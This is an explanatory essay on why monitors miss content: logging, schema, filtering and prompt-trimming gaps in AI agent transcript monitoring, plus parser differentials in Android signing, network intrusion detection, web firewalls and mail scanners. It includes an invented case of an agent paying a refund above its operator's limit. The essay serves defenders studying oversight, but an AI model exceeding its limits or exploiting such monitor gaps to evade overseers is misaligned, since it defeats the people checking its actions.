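# How assumptions about data format leave gaps in what monitors see

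## What a monitor reads, and how content drops out before it is judged

A monitor is a program, an AI model or a person that reads records of a system's activity and flags what looks wrong. Intrusion detection systems monitor network traffic, mail filters monitor attachments, and AI companies now monitor the work of their own AI systems. Almost all monitors read a record rather than watching the activity directly, and other software has already captured that record, sorted it into fields, discarded some of it and reformatted the rest.

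Each of those steps depends on assumptions about the content's format. Content that breaks an assumption can be lost before the monitor can judge it, and the monitor then reports no problem, just as it would if there were none. A coverage gap is content that exists in the system but never reaches the monitor in a form it can judge. The problem is older than AI. *For Want of a Nail* (Bratus, 2014), a set of slides on famous software flaws, traces one form of it to Ptacek and Newsham's 1998 paper on network intrusion detection.

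### The record an AI agent leaves

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and decides for itself what to do next. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, describe it as running in a loop and using tools, which are external functions such as a web browser or a code runner. The language model inside the agent only produces output. The software around the model, called the scaffold, checks that output for a tool call, which is a request to run a function with specific inputs. The scaffold then runs the function and passes what it returns, called the tool result, back to the model.

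*Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (Wynne and Ududec, 2025) describes the usual order of messages in a transcript. A system message sets the agent's role and context, and a user message gives the task. The model's messages then alternate with tool results until the attempt ends. A single model message can include hidden reasoning, visible commentary and a tool call.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a transcript as the complete record of one attempt at a task, and distinguishes it from the outcome. An agent may end by writing that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. Even a perfect transcript is a record of messages, so finding out what happened in the world may require looking elsewhere.

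Perfect transcripts are also harder to obtain than the definition suggests. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note that an agent's instructions come partly from the test, partly from the scaffold and partly from the model's provider, so reconstructing what the agent saw can take work. They call missing context "the most common blocker" among the practical obstacles to analysing agent logs.

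### One refund, five stages

In an invented example, an airline's support agent grants a customer a refund far above the limit its operator set in the system message. The tool call identifies the booking, and the tool result contains a status, a line of confirmation text and the amount paid. There are five stages between this refund and a verdict on it. The software behaviour described at each stage comes from published documentation.

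First, code has to record the event, and anything that happens outside the messages may go unrecorded. Dubois and colleagues list file operations, network requests and raw calls to other services among the things that logs *may* contain, so some logs lack them. If the refund tool pays through a second system, the transcript holds only what the tool returned to the agent. Logging can also be off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a single setting that disabled both the blocking and the logging of flagged traffic. The monitor can't detect a missing entry because it has no independent list of events to check the log against.

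**Storage.** A parser, which is code that turns raw bytes or text into structured fields, now reads the event, and a schema states which fields the record may contain and the type of each. Suppose a developer wrote the schema when the refund tool returned only a status and a line of text, and the tool's maker added the amount later. Pydantic, a widely used Python library for defining schemas, ignores extra fields by default and raises no error, according to its documentation page *Models*. The amount would be missing from the stored record, but the record would still be valid. A developer can instead set Pydantic to reject records with unknown fields or to keep those fields. *Models* also states that Pydantic guarantees the types of its output but not of its input, and that converting a value to the expected type can lose information.

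Parsers also skip content in more ordinary ways. Brodin, Sultanik and Surovič, whose abstract appears in the LangSec Workshop's *Papers & Slides* (2023), looked for parts of a file that could be changed without affecting the program's output. In a corpus of over a thousand PDF files, the parser completely ignored at least 5% of each file on average. Most of that is presumably harmless padding, but because skipping this much is normal, it doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to investigate.

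Damage to a stored log can also go unnoticed. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs its agent tests in Inspect, an open-source framework. In late 2026, UK AISI listed a fix to the way Inspect reads truncated logs. Inspect had been reading some of them as empty, so a log that had lost its contents could be mistaken for one that never had any. These logs now raise an error.

Reading everything costs money, so someone decides what to review. Inspect Scout is Meridian Labs' library for running automated readers, called scanners, over transcripts. Its documentation describes how users can narrow a collection by task, model or number. Each scanner also receives only the kinds of message its developer specifies. Meridian Labs' *Custom Scanners* warns that if the developer specifies no kind of message or event, the library never calls the scanner.

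Choices about which data to include are often sensible for one purpose and wrong for another. In their worked example, Dubois and colleagues wanted to know whether refusals were distorting scores on a hacking test, and they dropped incomplete runs before the analysis. That is good practice for calculating a score, but a safety monitor with the same filter would never see a run that crashed just after the refund went through. Their first, crude scanner searched only the model's own messages for phrases of refusal, and a scanner built that way would not read the tool result that contains the amount. Whole categories of use can also be left out. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* implies this when it reports that the company had widened its offline monitoring to "most other forms" of internal agent use. The monitor's figures don't show any of these gaps, because they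 count only the runs that were selected.

An AI monitor needs a prompt, so code has to convert the selected fields into text. Scout's standard routine leaves out system messages by default, according to Meridian Labs' *Scanner Tools*, and developers can set it to omit reasoning or tool calls and their output as well. Trimming can help because scanners handle long transcripts poorly, and Dubois and colleagues recommend passing on only the relevant messages and splitting long transcripts into pieces.

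In the refund case, though, the default removes the limit. The monitor sees a customer ask for money and an agent pay it, but sees no rule that the payment could have broken. Kirgis and colleagues make the general point that to classify an agent's run on a test as cheating, an analyst needs all the instructions the agent was given. Unless the code marks where it cut something, the shortened conversation looks complete.

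**Judgement.** The monitor makes its first decision at this stage, and it can decide badly. Dubois and colleagues found that their scanner sometimes carried on with the agent's task instead of grading it. They also cite language models' tendency to overlook material in the middle of a long text. A better model or a clearer prompt may fix these failures of the monitor, but neither will recover an amount that the schema dropped three stages earlier.

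### Coverage and detection rate

A coverage gap and a wrong judgement both leave a bad item unflagged, so they can't be told apart by the outcome alone. One way to distinguish them is to give the monitor the complete item with its context. If the monitor then flags the item, the earlier miss was a coverage gap, and if it doesn't, the judgement is at fault.

The two also need separate numbers. Coverage is the share of relevant content that reaches the monitor in a form it can judge. The detection rate is the share of bad items that the monitor flags *among those it was shown*. Suppose the system records 90% of bad items, passes 80% of the recorded ones to the monitor, and the monitor flags 95% of what it sees. The share caught overall is

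0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.684,

or 68.4%, while the reported detection rate is 95%. With 1,000 bad items, the log never receives 100 and the selection leaves out another 180. The monitor reads 720, flags 684 and misjudges 36. So 280 of the 316 misses happen before any judgement, and a team that studies only the monitor's errors will be studying the other 36.

A flawless monitor would raise the total only to 72%, the share of bad items that reach it. Passing on every recorded item, without improving the monitor, would raise it to 85.5%. An analyst who knows about the monitor's 5% error and corrects for it by dividing 684 by 0.95 will estimate that there were 720 bad items in all. That estimate omits the other 280, and its uncertainty doesn't account for them either.

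The 85.5% figure is based on the assumption that the monitor would do as well on the newly included items as on the old ones, which may be optimistic. Content tends to drop out because it has an unusual form, and a monitor that has only processed content in the usual form might do worse on unusual content.

Published accuracy figures for AI monitors are mostly detection rates in this sense. Kirgis and colleagues had two models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judge whether errors or ambiguities in a 50-task airline benchmark had caused agents' failures. Measured against the researchers' manual review, GPT-5 found 92% of the flawed tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 96%, but only 66% and 73% of their flags were correct. Each model had the full transcript, the policy text and the answer key. The figures therefore measure judgement under complete coverage, as the researchers intended.

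Dubois and colleagues report an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 0.998 for their refusal scanner, validated on 400 samples. They recommend running the scanner first and then drawing the validation set from its results. Where a scanner reports only its positive findings, they also recommend that people review a sample of what it did not flag. This catches wrong judgements, but no sample of the results can include a run that a filter removed before the scan.

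### When two parsers read one file differently

In the cases so far, the monitor received less than it should. A monitor can also receive the whole file but parse it differently from the program that acts on it. When two parsers read the same input as different content, the mismatch is called a parser differential. The monitor's check may then be correct about everything it read but have no bearing on what the program does.

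The Android package-signing flaw of 2013 arose because two parsers read the same archive differently. Android apps arrive as archives with a cryptographic signature, and the system is supposed to install an app only if the signature matches the contents. The verifier used a parser written in Java, and the installer used one written in C++. The archive format allowed two files with the same name and did not specify which one to use. The verifier checked one copy and the installer installed the other, so an attacker could install unsigned code even though the signature check worked correctly on the copy it read. The flaw's entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, *CVE-2013-4787*, lists Android 1.6 to 4.2 as affected. A second flaw in the same pair of parsers came from a length field that the verifier could misread as a negative number, which made it look for the file's data in the wrong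 place.

According to Bratus, the first fixes patched the two parsers but kept both. The final fix made verification and installation use the same parser. Proponents of language-theoretic security, which treats every input format as a formal language, would favour this remedy.

In *A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns*, Ali and Smith (2023) sorted 18 such cases, including both Android flaws, by eight root causes. A single case can have several causes. The right-hand column below applies their list to a monitor that reads a copy of what another program acts on.

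| Root cause in Ali and Smith | What goes wrong | Bearing on a monitor that reads a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Programming bugs | One parser miscounts, as in the second Android flaw | Applies, though a patch can cure it |
| Ambiguous delimiters | The parsers disagree about where a field ends, and one reads a truncated version | Applies if the logging code stops where the acting program reads on |
| Higher-order differentials | A disagreement in one format causes another in a format that contains it | Applies strongly, since logs wrap one format inside another |
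| Different canonical forms | Two programs tidy the same input by different rules | Applies if the logging code rewrites content before storing it |
| Ignored semantics | Both parsers find the same fields, and one ignores a field that changes the meaning | Applies strongly, since a monitor may not know what every field does |
| Ambiguous semantics | A valid input gives two values for one name, as in the first Android flaw | Applies wherever agent and monitor use different parsers |
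| Human interaction | A person understands the display differently from the computer | Applies when people review the record |
| Ambiguous specification | The rules are unclear, or several sets of rules compete | Applies when different makers write the tool and the logging code |

None of the eight drops out. The higher-order cases matter especially for AI agents, because a tool result is often text inside a structured message inside a log file. In Zoom's chat system in 2022, two parsers counted different numbers of bytes in a malformed character, so the server parsed one message where the receiving client parsed two, although the original mistake was a layer below the messages.

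Ignored semantics may be the hardest cause to find by testing. In the survey's example, a proxy server in front of the code-hosting service GitLab was supposed to rewrite requests of a certain type. A header in the request could change its type, but the proxy ignored that header while the server behind it obeyed it. Ali and Smith stress that comparing the two parsers' output would have revealed nothing, since both had read the header correctly. The survey can't be used to judge how common each cause is, because they picked cases whose cause they could establish from public information and deliberately limited the number per category.

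A monitor of AI agents is in one respect worse off than the Android verifier, which started from the same file as the installer. The monitor usually starts from a copy that another program has already parsed and written out again, so the content can differ from what the agent receives even if their parsers are identical. Ali and Smith's proposal is close to what is needed here. They suggest comparing the intermediate forms a program produces from its input, as well as the parsed result.

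Agent software has already had a bug of this kind. The late-2026 Inspect release that dealt with truncated logs also fixed tool approval, the step that checks a tool call before the tool runs. According to UK AISI, this step had been receiving "unvalidated or differently converted arguments", which would mean it could approve one set of values while the tool ran on another.

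## Network intrusion detection systems since 1998

A network intrusion detection system reads copies of traffic addressed to other machines and raises an alarm when the traffic matches a known attack. To do that, it has to repeat work that those machines' operating systems do. A sender splits its data into packets, each with a header that gives an address, a position in the sequence and a checksum for detecting damage. Packets can arrive late, twice or not at all. The receiving machine throws out the bad ones, puts the rest in order and hands the rejoined data to a program such as a web server. A passive detector, which only listens, tries to reconstruct the same data from its own copies of the packets.

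Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, argued that a detector often can't determine how the target machine will handle traffic, however good the detector's code is, because the packets don't contain enough information. A machine that runs out of memory discards packets that reach it, and the detector can't easily tell when this happens. Operating systems also differ in how they treat a packet with a bad checksum. The detector is usually elsewhere on the network, so it may capture a packet that never reaches the target, whereas the verifier and installer in the Android case opened the same archive. The detector's designers have to pick one assumption for each such case, and that assumption will be wrong for some machines.

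"Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service: Eluding Network Intrusion Detection" (1998) describes two errors that occur when a detector and its target handle packets differently. In insertion, the detector accepts a packet that the target rejects, so the detector's copy of the data contains extra material. In evasion, the detector rejects a packet that the target accepts, so its copy is incomplete. An attacker who can cause either error can get an attack to the target while the detector searches different data for it. Passive detectors also fail open, meaning traffic keeps flowing when the detector crashes or falls behind.

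### The 1998 tests

Ptacek and Newsham tested four popular products: RealSecure, NetRanger, SessionWall-3 and NFR, a general monitoring engine that users could turn into a detector. Every test used the same well-known attack on web servers. All four products flagged the attack in two baseline tests that sent it in ordinary form, so a missing signature could not explain later misses. The other 25 tests varied how the packets carried the attack. In almost all of these, a target machine running the FreeBSD operating system printed what it received, which gave the testers an independent record of whether the attack had arrived.

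The table tallies the published results, leaving out the baselines and any test that the researchers could not run on a product.

| Product | Raised an alarm when the target had received no attack | Raised no alarm when the target had received one |
|---|---|---|
| RealSecure | 6 of 7 tests | 12 of 18 tests |
| NetRanger | 2 of 4 | 9 of 14 |
| SessionWall-3 | 2 of 7 | 12 of 18 |
| NFR | 6 of 6 | 10 of 18 |

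These totals are rough. The paper's prose and its results table differ on a few tests, and Ptacek and Newsham warn that the products can't be ranked by number of failures, because a single bug can make a product fail a whole group of tests. That happened with fragmentation, which splits one packet into several smaller ones. Seven of the 25 tests used it, and no product passed any of those it took. NetRanger has fewer results because the testers could reach it only over the internet, at an organisation that already used it. The columns also don't correspond exactly to insertion and evasion, since a detector can miss an attack through both kinds of error.

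The testers confirmed separately that NFR could reassemble fragments, but the part of it that searched a TCP stream for attacks didn't work when the stream had arrived in fragments. (TCP is the protocol that numbers data and delivers it in order.) RealSecure's playback screen, on which administrators could watch a connection live, showed packets without the checks that its signature engine applied, so an administrator could see a different version of a session from the one the engine analyzed.

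### Changing the traffic

Ptacek and Newsham thought that vendors had not tested their products adequately. More testing would have caught the fragmentation failures, but it would not have fixed every problem. Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, separated the failures that a diligent programmer can fix from those that need outside knowledge. If a detector lacks code for part of a protocol, someone can write it. But more code cannot supply facts about how a particular target handles a case that the standard leaves open, or whether a packet will reach the target.

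Their remedy was a traffic normaliser, a device that a site's incoming traffic passes through before it reaches the detector or the target. It rewrites or drops packets that a receiver could interpret in more than one way, so that the detector and the target get the same unambiguous version. Android's engineers could make two programs share one parser, but nobody could do that for every operating system on a network, so the normaliser removes the inputs on which their parsers would differ.

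Handley and colleagues examined packet headers field by field to work out how receivers might treat unusual values. They identified more than 70 normalisations and built a working version, norm, in about 4,800 lines of code. On a recorded sample of 100,000 packets from the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's internet link, norm made 112,308 changes. All but 757 were to the IP header, which contains addressing and routing information, and most of these IP header changes were simple adjustments.

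With every check switched on, norm processed 101,000 packets (397 megabits) a second from that sample on a PC costing under $1,000. The PC copied the same packets without examining them at 727,270 a second, so checking took about six times as long as copying. Both tests moved packets between two areas of memory and left out the network hardware. The researchers inferred that a version running in the operating system's kernel could keep up with a 100-megabit link in both directions.

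Normalisers also alter legitimate traffic, which was a bigger problem than their effect on speed. For example, a normaliser may raise the counter that limits how many routers a packet can cross. This helps ensure that the packet reaches its target, but it breaks traceroute, a standard tool for diagnosing network faults, which depends on that counter.

The normaliser also has to store the state of open connections, and an attacker can try to fill its memory. Unlike a passive detector, it can then fail closed and drop connections, but some of those may be legitimate. Two machines opening a TCP connection can set a scaling factor for how much data the receiver will accept at once, but they send it only at the start, so a normaliser that restarts mid-connection loses it. Handley and colleagues knew of no fully reliable way to infer it. The normaliser can save the factor somewhere that survives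 a restart, or it can block the option altogether, which slows fast long-distance connections.

Normalisation doesn't remove every ambiguity. One TCP feature affects the data differently depending on a setting in the receiving application, and a normaliser that doesn't know the setting can't choose the correct reading. The researchers thought this was unlikely to matter in practice, because the protocols they knew of kept the setting fixed for a whole connection.

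### Learning how each target reads

Active mapping, which Umesh Shankar and Vern Paxson described in 2003, uses a tool to profile how each machine on a site handles unusual packets, along with the network between that machine and the detector. The detector then uses the profile to interpret each packet as the receiving machine would. Most of the mapping is done in advance, so it adds little work during monitoring. Because the method doesn't alter traffic, diagnostic tools such as traceroute keep working.

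Two years earlier, Handley and colleagues had considered this kind of database and doubted that anyone could build one for a large site. They also noted that the detector would need a model of every variant of every operating system and application in use there. If someone upgrades a machine, the detector keeps applying the rules from the old profile until the next mapping, and no error appears. A profile also can't predict that a machine will briefly run out of memory.

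A detector can also contain several sets of reassembly rules and apply the set assigned to each target. A December 2007 post on the IDS mailing list groups these "target-specific algorithms" with profiling. An administrator could assign the sets by hand, without probing, but the detector would then depend on the site's inventory being correct.

If the detector has no information about the target, it can follow every possible reading of the data in parallel. This works well for a single ambiguity, such as which of two keys deletes a character during a login, but badly when ambiguous packets accumulate. If *k* packets have two readings each, they can produce 2^*k* versions of the data, which is more than a million for twenty packets.

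The 2007 post adds another approach, in which the target machine works with the detector in real time. The detector then has evidence of what the target did and needs to infer less. The drawback is that someone has to install and maintain software on the protected machines, whereas much of the appeal of network monitoring is that a few sensors can cover a whole site. It is hard to say how far commercial products had improved by then. According to the post, some tests of detectors included evasion, but to the poster's knowledge they were proprietary, so outsiders had difficulty judging the results.

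### What Zeek records about its own limits

Ptacek and Newsham had suggested that a detector unable to reconstruct a connection could at least report it as abnormal. Handley and colleagues objected that this would cause false alarms, because real networks carry a fair amount of strange but harmless traffic. Zeek, the open-source monitor that Paxson created under the name Bro, has reported abnormal connections in a similar way for years, and its logs contain evidence for both positions.

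Zeek's analysers parse particular protocols. When one of them encounters something unexpected, Zeek can write an entry to a file called weird.log. Zeek (2019) lists malformed connections, faulty hardware and attempts to confuse the sensor among the possible causes, and adds that most entries won't be anything unusual. Zeek's documentation page *weird.log and notice.log* reports that one day on a home network produced 875 entries of 15 types, with 553 of a single type. The page says that analysts can often ignore these entries because there are so many.

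Zeek can log fewer entries than there are anomalies because its default settings ignore four types entirely, log some others only once per connection or once per machine, and suppress certain repeats. Past a threshold, it logs only a sample of the events. A separate script counts how many times Zeek detected each type in each 15-minute interval, and these counts are better for calculating a rate.

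Zeek's weird.log records only what the developers of each analyser chose to treat as unexpected. If Zeek's parser accepts a packet as normal but the target interprets it differently, nothing appears in weird.log, and no setting changes this. The target may therefore have received different data even when weird.log is empty.

Zeek records parser failures in a separate file. Zeek's *analyzer.log* describes a connection in which a client tried to start an encrypted session and the server replied in plain text. Zeek's parser read two letters of ordinary text where the version number should have been and recorded an error. The main connection log showed a completed connection with no missing bytes, so an analyst who checked only that log would have seen nothing odd. The volume of entries is also a problem. In a summary from the same reference network, one HTTP error accounts for 165,341 entries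 and the next most common error for 162.

Zeek tries several parsers on a connection and detaches those that don't fit. A detached parser does no further analysis of that connection (Grashöfer, 2025, *Protocol Identification in Zeek*). In versions 5.1 to 7.1, Zeek also removed a protocol from the connection log's service field if it had identified the protocol and then stopped parsing it. Version 7.2 keeps the protocol's name there and can mark it as removed. This doesn't recover the unparsed content, but it lets analysts tell a connection that Zeek stopped parsing from one whose protocol it never identified.

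Zeek has an optional log for packet types it has no parser for. According to Zeek, the log contains the first bytes of the unknown header. It can help users discover that a type exists but not measure how much of it there is, because by default, as Grashöfer explains, Zeek logs the first few sightings of a type and then only one in every 100,000. The log also covers only the lower layers of the network. According to a reply to biswa61 in *Unknown protocol handling in zeek*, the event behind the log isn't meant for unknown application protocols running over TCP or UDP, the two main ways of carrying application data.

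The documentation for some monitoring suites shows their parsing limits. *A powerful, easily deployable network traffic analysis tool suite*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, has a table that marks which tools handle each protocol, and several cells are blank. Zeek's logs give evidence of what happened on a particular network, whereas a table like this shows only the intended coverage.

### Estimating traffic that the sensor never captured

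All of these logs concern packets that Zeek received. For packets that it didn't receive, Zeek uses a feature of TCP. A receiving machine sends back acknowledgements of the data that has reached it. If Zeek captures an acknowledgement for data it never saw, the data must have existed and the sensor must have missed it. The refund agent's monitor had no independent list of events to check its log against, and acknowledgements provide part of such a list. Zeek calculates

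capture loss = (acknowledgements for unseen data ÷ all acknowledgements seen) × 100.

Zeek's *capture_loss.log and reporter.log* gives an example in which 41 of 9,944 acknowledgements referred to data Zeek had not seen, and treats this 0.41% loss as tolerable. Zeek repeats the calculation every 15 minutes and by default treats a loss above 10% as too much.

The estimate can expose losses that the sensor's own counters miss. In the thread *Regarding bro capture_loss*, an administrator named Maji describes a sensor that reported zero dropped packets while capture loss was above 40%. Both figures could be right, because the sensor counts only packets it drops after receiving them, and an overloaded switch can discard copies before they reach it. A reply compares capture loss to a car's "Check engine" light, because it shows that something is wrong but not where. It suggests checking the share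 of connections with any loss. If that is also 40%, a lot of traffic is missing, whereas 1% would point to a small number of broken connections. The reply also recommends a small count reconciliation, which involves sending nine known requests and checking that nine entries appear in the log.

Capture loss covers only TCP, and it is a percentage of acknowledgements, so it doesn't measure the share of bytes missed, let alone the share of attacks. If the sensor misses both the data and the acknowledgement, neither enters the calculation. A building whose link was never connected to the sensor therefore adds nothing to the reported loss. Zeek raises a separate notice when it sees almost no acknowledgements, which would detect a sensor that receives no traffic, but not one that receives half the site's connections intact.

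A program that reads a complete log can still miss some of its content. In *Ignoring corrupt line*, kransom reported errors from Zeek's own summary script after an upgrade. A project member replied that the developers had added new details to the connection log but had not updated the summary script to match until some time later. The script treated valid lines as corrupt because it still expected the old format. It did print an error, which Pydantic by default would not have done for an extra field.

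### After encryption

In 1998 Ptacek and Newsham briefly mentioned encrypted traffic, noting that decrypting packets would use up a detector's processing time. They expected demand for such decryption to grow, but for most traffic the detector doesn't have the key. TLS, the encryption behind secure websites, leaves packet headers readable. Normalisers and host profiles can therefore still help a detector assemble a correct copy of the data, but the detector can't read it.

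Zeek's loss figures do not account for encryption. If the sensor captures every packet of an encrypted connection, capture loss is zero, but the monitor can judge almost none of the content. It can still record information about the connection. In the failed session from Zeek's example, the logs include the addresses, the time, the number of bytes and the name of the site requested.

Some tools infer activity from what remains visible in encrypted traffic. Zeek's *Meet Spicy* (2025) lists add-on logs of inferred keystrokes, file transfers and login attempts in SSH, an encrypted protocol for controlling other computers, and others that identify VPN traffic. An analyst can learn from such a log that a file transfer probably took place, but cannot read the file.

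Inspection moved to places where the content is unencrypted. Security software on the sending or receiving machine can read data before encryption or after decryption. Handley and colleagues had set that option aside in 2001 as "tantamount to giving up on network intrusion detection". Organisations also use proxies, which decrypt traffic, inspect it and encrypt it again before passing it on. A proxy does not have to predict which packets the server will accept, because it opens its own connection to the server. But it still has to parse the HTTP requests, and its parser can interpret them differently from the server's.

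## Web firewalls and mail attachment scanners

A web application firewall examines each HTTP request before a website's server receives it, and a mail attachment scanner examines each message on its way to an inbox. Unlike a passive network detector, both are in the path of the traffic, usually receive it unencrypted, and can block a message as well as report it.

Web firewalls and mail attachment scanners still have the weakness that Android's package checker had. The filter parses a message into fields or attachments and checks those. If it finds nothing wrong, it passes on the original bytes, and the server or mail program parses them again with different code.

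### Where a web request ends

One connection can carry many requests in a row, so every machine on the route has to work out where each request ends. HTTP/1.1 has two ways to mark the length of a request's body. A Content-Length header gives the number of bytes. A Transfer-Encoding header can indicate that the body will arrive in chunks, each preceded by its size, with a chunk of size zero at the end. Chunks let a sender start before the total length is known.

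An HTTP request with both a Content-Length and a Transfer-Encoding header can end in two different places, depending on which header is used. If the firewall uses one and the server uses the other, the server may treat the last part of the body as the start of a new request. The firewall treated those bytes as data inside a request it had allowed, so it never ran its checks for a request's address and headers on them. Security researchers call this request smuggling.

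Some early software had an innocent reason to send both Transfer-Encoding and Content-Length headers. It chunked the body and added an estimated length for progress bars, according to Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke in *HTTP/1.1*, the current standard (RFC 9112, June 2022). The standard therefore specifies which header takes precedence and doesn't treat the two as incompatible.

The HTTP standard forbids senders from using Content-Length and Transfer-Encoding together. A server that receives both may reject the request or follow Transfer-Encoding alone, but it must close the connection after responding so that leftover bytes can't be read as a second request. A proxy must remove the Content-Length before forwarding such a request. If a request has a Transfer-Encoding but chunked isn't the final encoding, no recipient can reliably determine the request's length, and the server must return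 an error and close the connection. The server must do the same if the Content-Length is invalid, unless the header just repeats one valid number.

For some other faults, such as headers that continue over several lines in an obsolete style, a server can reject the request or rewrite it into a standard form. Either option prevents the next program from interpreting the request differently. Fielding and colleagues warn that lenient parsing is risky when several programs receive the same message and each tolerates different faults. They also advise against quietly correcting an invalid first line, because someone may have made it invalid deliberately to get past a filter.

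Under the rule on conflicting lengths, a message with both headers "ought to be handled as an error", but "ought" is not one of the standard's defined terms for requirements, such as MUST and SHOULD. While the standard was still a draft, Nottingham (2021) asked the HTTP working group whether to strengthen the word. Researchers had reported what appeared to be a deployment open to smuggling even when its software followed the specification closely. The published standard kept "ought", so a server can accept a message with both headers and still conform.

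HTTP/2 has a built-in message length, but many servers that accept HTTP/2 translate it into HTTP/1.1 for the machines behind them, and the translation adds another statement of length that can conflict with the others. PortSwigger's *HTTP/1.1 must die* (2025) argues that the fixes so far have only made the problem "look solved". The standard is still changing. In March 2026, the IETF's *Security Considerations for Optimistic Protocol Transitions in HTTP/1.1* (2026) added requirements for clients that ask to switch protocols mid-connection and send data before the server has agreed.

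### Disagreements inside the request

A firewall and a server can identify the same end to a request and still interpret its contents differently. *WAFFLED* (Akhavani, Jabiyev and colleagues, 2025) tested for such differences with five firewalls, from Amazon (AWS), Cloudflare, Google (Cloud Armor) and Microsoft (Azure), plus the open-source ModSecurity. The tests covered three formats for a request's body: multipart, which divides the body into separate parts and is common for file uploads, and JSON and XML, which hold structured data.

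The researchers began with simple attacks that all the firewalls' standard rules blocked in preliminary tests. A program then kept each attack intact but altered the rest of the request, and sent 373,670 requests through the firewalls to small applications built on popular web frameworks. A request counted as a bypass only if the firewall let it through and the application parsed it and recovered the attack. As with the baseline tests of 1998, a missing signature can't explain the misses.

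| Format of the body | Firewalls that supported it | Classes of bypass | Unique bypasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multipart | 5 of 5 | 12 | 351 |
| JSON | 5 of 5 | 5 | 557 |
| XML | 2 of 5 | 7 | 299 |

The 1,207 bypasses come from far fewer underlying faults. The researchers counted each pairing of firewall and framework separately, and they counted two different characters inserted at the same spot as two bypasses. The 24 classes are probably a better guide to the number of distinct problems. Every framework accepted at least one bypass. The paper's abstract lists AWS among the firewalls with confirmed bypasses, but its results show none for AWS, and its later sections cite the lack of AWS bypasses as evidence that strict parsing works.

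In one of the paper's examples, a request declares the separator between its parts in a standardised form that the framework supports but the firewall doesn't. The firewall uses a different separator and so examines harmless filler, while the framework reads the attack.

According to Akhavani and colleagues, most of the firewalls let malformed requests pass because they can't parse them. If the researchers had counted every request that got through as a bypass, rather than using a strict definition, more than half of the altered requests could have qualified. The frameworks often reject such requests themselves, so the danger is smaller than that figure suggests, but these firewalls fail open and depend on the server to be stricter than they are.

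A firewall's multipart parser matters even for sites that don't use multipart, because the sender chooses the format. The researchers collected 100 password-reset pages from popular sites and excluded about half for practical reasons, such as language. More than two-thirds of the sites used an older, simpler form encoding. When the researchers converted those requests to multipart, over 90% of the sites accepted them. That percentage comes from a few dozen sites, all tested on one type of page, so it is only a rough estimate for the web as a whole.

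Google rated the report as a high-priority vulnerability and paid a reward. Cloudflare confirmed the bypasses and was working on a fix when the paper came out, and ModSecurity acknowledged all those reported to it. Microsoft acknowledged the bypasses in the ruleset that had been its default during the study, and said it was already moving customers to a newer one that addressed them. A better ruleset may help because it can include checks for malformed requests, even though the researchers attribute the bypasses to firewalls misparsing requests before applying any rules.

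The researchers also built a proxy called HTTP-Normalizer, which applies the idea of the 2001 traffic normaliser to request bodies. It uses a strict parser, generated from the grammar in the standards, to read each body into a data structure that can't represent an invalid message. The proxy then writes a new body from that structure and forwards it. If it can't do this because the body is malformed or uses a deprecated feature, it rejects the request.

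In a test on 63 bypasses drawn from all 12 multipart classes, the tool rejected 55 and rewrote 8, and Cloudflare's firewall blocked all 8 rewritten versions. This is a good result for multipart, but the abstract says the tool handles every bypass in the paper, and the working version doesn't process JSON or XML, which account for 856 of the 1,207 bypasses.

### How MIME nests attachments

Email began as plain ASCII text, which covers unaccented letters, digits and basic punctuation. *Re: What's Up Johnny?* (2019), a paper on attacks against encrypted mail, recounts that a format called MIME arrived in 1992 so that people could send other kinds of file. A MIME message is a tree of parts. Its header can declare the message to be multipart and give a boundary, a string that separates the parts. Each part has its own headers and can itself be multipart. For example, a message with formatted text,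 inline images and a PDF might have an outer container that holds the PDF and an inner container, with the text and images in the inner one.

MIME also has to turn attachments into text, because the mail system it was built for reliably carried only ASCII. Base64 converts any file into letters, digits and a couple of symbols. Quoted-printable leaves ordinary text readable and encodes only the other characters. Another header gives the encoding each part uses.

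To scan that PDF, a filter has to find the boundary, split the message there, read the part's headers, choose a decoder and run it. An error at one step affects every later step. If the filter misses a boundary, it never reads the headers of the part that follows, and the PDF remains undecoded inside another part.

Andarzian, Meyers and Poll point out in *Email Smuggling with Differential Fuzzing of MIME Parsers* that the mail server, the spam and virus filters, and the recipient's mail program each go through these steps in turn for a single message. Developers quickly find and fix disagreements between these programs that spoil ordinary mail, but those that appear only in unusual messages may never matter to anyone except an attacker.

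The Exim mail server can block attachments by file extension, but versions up to 4.97.1 misparsed a filename that continued over several header lines, so an executable file could reach a user's mailbox (Rapid7's *CVE-2024-39929* (2024)). The flaw became public in July 2024, and Rapid7's list of fixes has an entry for Gentoo Linux dated August 2026.

### Tests of mail filters

Zhang, Chen and colleagues presented the first systematic evaluation of this problem at a computer security conference in 2024, and again at Black Hat Asia in 2025, as *Inbox Invasion*. Until then, people had found such disagreements by hand, mostly one at a time. The team developed a testing method, MIMEminer, to search for them and applied it to 16 content detectors, including those of Gmail and iCloud, and 7 mail programs, including Outlook and Thunderbird. They found 19 new ways for an attachment to evade detection,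 in three categories, which together affected every service and mail program tested.

Google, Apple, Coremail, Tencent and the projects behind Amavis and MIME-tools acknowledged the reports, though that does not mean they all fixed the problem. MIME-tools, a library that Perl mail filters use for parsing, did change. Skoll (2024), in *SECURITY: New release of MIME-tools*, announced a check that flags a message as ambiguous if one of its parts repeats certain structural headers, or if one of those headers repeats a parameter. Filters built on the library can now detect that a message has more than one possible reading, but the library leaves the handling of such messages to the filter. Amavis, for example, flags ambiguous messages but delivers them by default.

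Andarzian and colleagues' study shows that a large count of parsing differences can come from far fewer causes. They ran two automatic test generators against the parsers of four open-source programs: the mail server Postfix, the spam filter SpamAssassin, the virus filter ClamAV and the mail program Evolution. At least one of the first three parsers gave a different result from Evolution's on 448 messages from one generator and 349 from the other. The team traced these differences to 15 root causes. Some involved malformed or duplicate headers, and others decoding. The team inspected only about half the messages in the largest groups, so they may have missed a few causes.

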